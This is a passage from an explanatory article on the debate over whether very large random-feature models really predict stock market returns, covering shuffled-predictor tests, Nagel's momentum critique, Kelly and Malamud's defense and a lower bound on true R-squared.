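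They also ran a test with shuffled predictors. For each forecast, they replaced the features with those from a randomly chosen run of consecutive months and left the returns unchanged. This keeps the features' slow movement but breaks their link with returns. They repeated the comparison 100 times, choosing the penalty in real time.

With the 12-month window, the real predictors gave a Sharpe ratio of 0.43, the same as the average for the shuffled sets. With the 120-month window, the real predictors had a t-statistic against the market of 2.46, higher than all 100 shuffled sets, which averaged 2.04. After also controlling for the window average, their t-statistic was 1.90, only at the 74th percentile of the shuffled sets.

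In this last test, the shuffled predictors still had average t-statistics of 1.33, 2.13 and 1.72 for the three windows. Useless predictors therefore produce t-statistics of roughly 2, so the usual cut-off of 1.96 is too lenient. This is probably because features from consecutive months still lead the model to give recent returns the most weight.

### A momentum strategy in disguise

Nagel (2025), in *Seemingly Virtuous Complexity in Return Prediction*, explains where those weights come from. When a ridgeless model has more features than observations, its forecast is a weighted sum of the returns in the training window. The weights depend on how similar the predictors in each past month are to the current ones. With thousands of random Fourier features, the similarity of two months is approximately

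exp(−2 × squared distance between their predictors),

which is 0.82 for a squared distance of 0.1 and 0.14 for a squared distance of 1.

With decades of data, the method would look for past months that resembled the present and average the returns that followed. With only 12 months, the most similar month is usually the latest one, because most of the predictors move slowly. The forecast therefore gives the most weight to recent returns, so the result is a momentum strategy. In volatile periods the predictors differ more from month to month, so the weights shrink and the investor holds less stock.

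Nagel tested this explanation in three ways.

- He built a simple strategy that gives the last 12 returns weights of 12/78 down to 1/78 and divides the result by the variance of the predictors. Its abnormal return had a t-statistic of 3.68, against 2.42 for the 12,000 features. Controlling for it removed about two thirds of the large model's abnormal return and left a t-statistic of 0.95.
- He added an artificial component to returns so that they tended to reverse. The large model kept betting that recent returns would continue and had a negative abnormal return, with a t-statistic of −1.84.
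- He randomly flipped the signs of the shocks to each predictor, which destroys most of the information in their direction but keeps their persistence and volatility. The ratio of abnormal return to its risk fell only from 0.255 to 0.228.

Kelly and Malamud had run a similar test with artificial predictors, and the strategy failed. Nagel points out that their predictors had constant volatility. The two results are consistent if the strategy depends on changes in the predictors' volatility but not on the direction in which they move. As Nagel concedes, volatility may itself be useful information, so the test with flipped signs doesn't show that the predictors are worthless. The reversal test is stronger evidence that the model didn't learn momentum from its 12 observations.

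### The defense

In *Understanding The Virtue of Complexity*, Kelly and Malamud (2025) argue that the criticisms have little bearing on the original theory or findings. They distinguish nominal complexity, the number of parameters, from effective complexity, and discuss how choosing the exact fit with the smallest coefficients itself acts as a penalty. They also object that Nagel's momentum strategy was distilled from the large model's results and was not an existing benchmark. Guo and colleagues reply that the plain historical average did exist beforehand and explains the performance about as well. This reply works for the 12-month model with an intercept, but less well for the original version with longer windows.

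Nagel's survey of the debate describes work by Buncic, who averaged the forecasts over many random draws before computing performance and found that the advantage of large models disappeared. Kelly and Malamud answer that an average of many small models is effectively a large model. This is a fair point about the number of features, but it makes their claim harder to refute, because a small model that does well after averaging no longer counts as small.

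Chen, Kelly and Malamud (2025), in *Limits To (Machine) Learning*, shift the question to how predictable returns would be if a forecaster knew the true relationship. They derive a lower bound,

true R-squared ≥ (measured R-squared + L)/(1 + L).

Here L is the sum of the squared weights that a forecast puts on the training outcomes, averaged over all forecasts. A plain average of n observations gives each a weight of 1/n, so L = 1/n, the familiar penalty for estimating one coefficient. L extends that penalty to any model whose forecast is a weighted sum of past outcomes. If returns are unpredictable, the measured R-squared should be about −L and the bound about zero. If L is 0.25 and the measured R-squared is zero, the bound is 20%.

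The logic, which compares a score with what useless predictors would get, is sound. Applied to Welch and Goyal's data, it gives a true R-squared of at least 20% for market returns, although the measured values are negative. By Campbell and Thompson's formula, an investor who knew a monthly relationship that strong could raise the average excess return more than twentyfold. Chen and colleagues note that the result seriously challenges standard asset-pricing models.

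It could also mean that the bound's assumptions fail. The derivation requires forecast errors to have constant variance and to be independent of the predictors at all dates. The volatility of stock returns changes over time, and an unexpected rise in prices immediately lowers the dividend yield, one of the predictors. Either problem could make the bound too high.

Even if the bound is right, it concerns accuracy in population. A large L means the available data are too few for the model to learn the relationship, which is a reason not to rely on its forecasts now.

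### Choosing the window and the model together

Kelly and colleagues chose a 12-month training window partly because it let them reach extreme ratios of features to observations with less computing. Nagel notes that the strategy did better with 12 months than with longer windows, which is odd if the model is learning a stable relationship. A relationship that changes over time could explain the result, since a short window drops outdated data.

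Coqueret and Laguerre show theoretically that the large model's error rises when the coefficients change between training and forecasting. In their replication, the strategy's average monthly return was about 4% over the full sample, but 0.5% in 1975–1989 and 7% in 2005–2019. Features that vary more sharply with the predictors made the results steadier but pushed the average return towards zero. Nagel's formula may explain this, since such features make even last month look unlike the present, so it gets little weight.

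Capponi and colleagues' procedure picks the model and the window jointly from past data, so it isn't tied to 12 months or to the largest model. Besides the gain in R-squared, it raised the monthly Sharpe ratio of a portfolio of 17 industries from 0.30 to 0.33 without more trading. A version that validated models only on recent data had less than half the R-squared, so short windows can harm model selection as much as estimation. These results are for industry returns, so they don't directly test the 12,000-feature model of the whole market, but they show that the largest model need not be the best choice at every date.

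### Questions that 90 years of returns leave open

The tests on shuffled and artificial data indicate that the 12-month strategy mostly doesn't depend on the direction of its predictors. Market data alone have much less power to show whether the large model adds anything to the 12-month average. The t-statistic of 1.46 over 90 years implies an annual ratio of extra return to risk of about 0.15. If that were the true ratio, an investor would need about 330 years of data for an 80% chance of a significant result.

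A negative out-of-sample R-squared also can't show whether returns are unpredictable or only too hard to learn, as Lazarus (2022) pointed out in *The Virtue of Complexity in Return Prediction*, a conference discussion of an early version of Kelly and colleagues' paper. A forecaster choosing a model today doesn't need to know which is true, because the 12-month average has done about as well as the 12,000 features.
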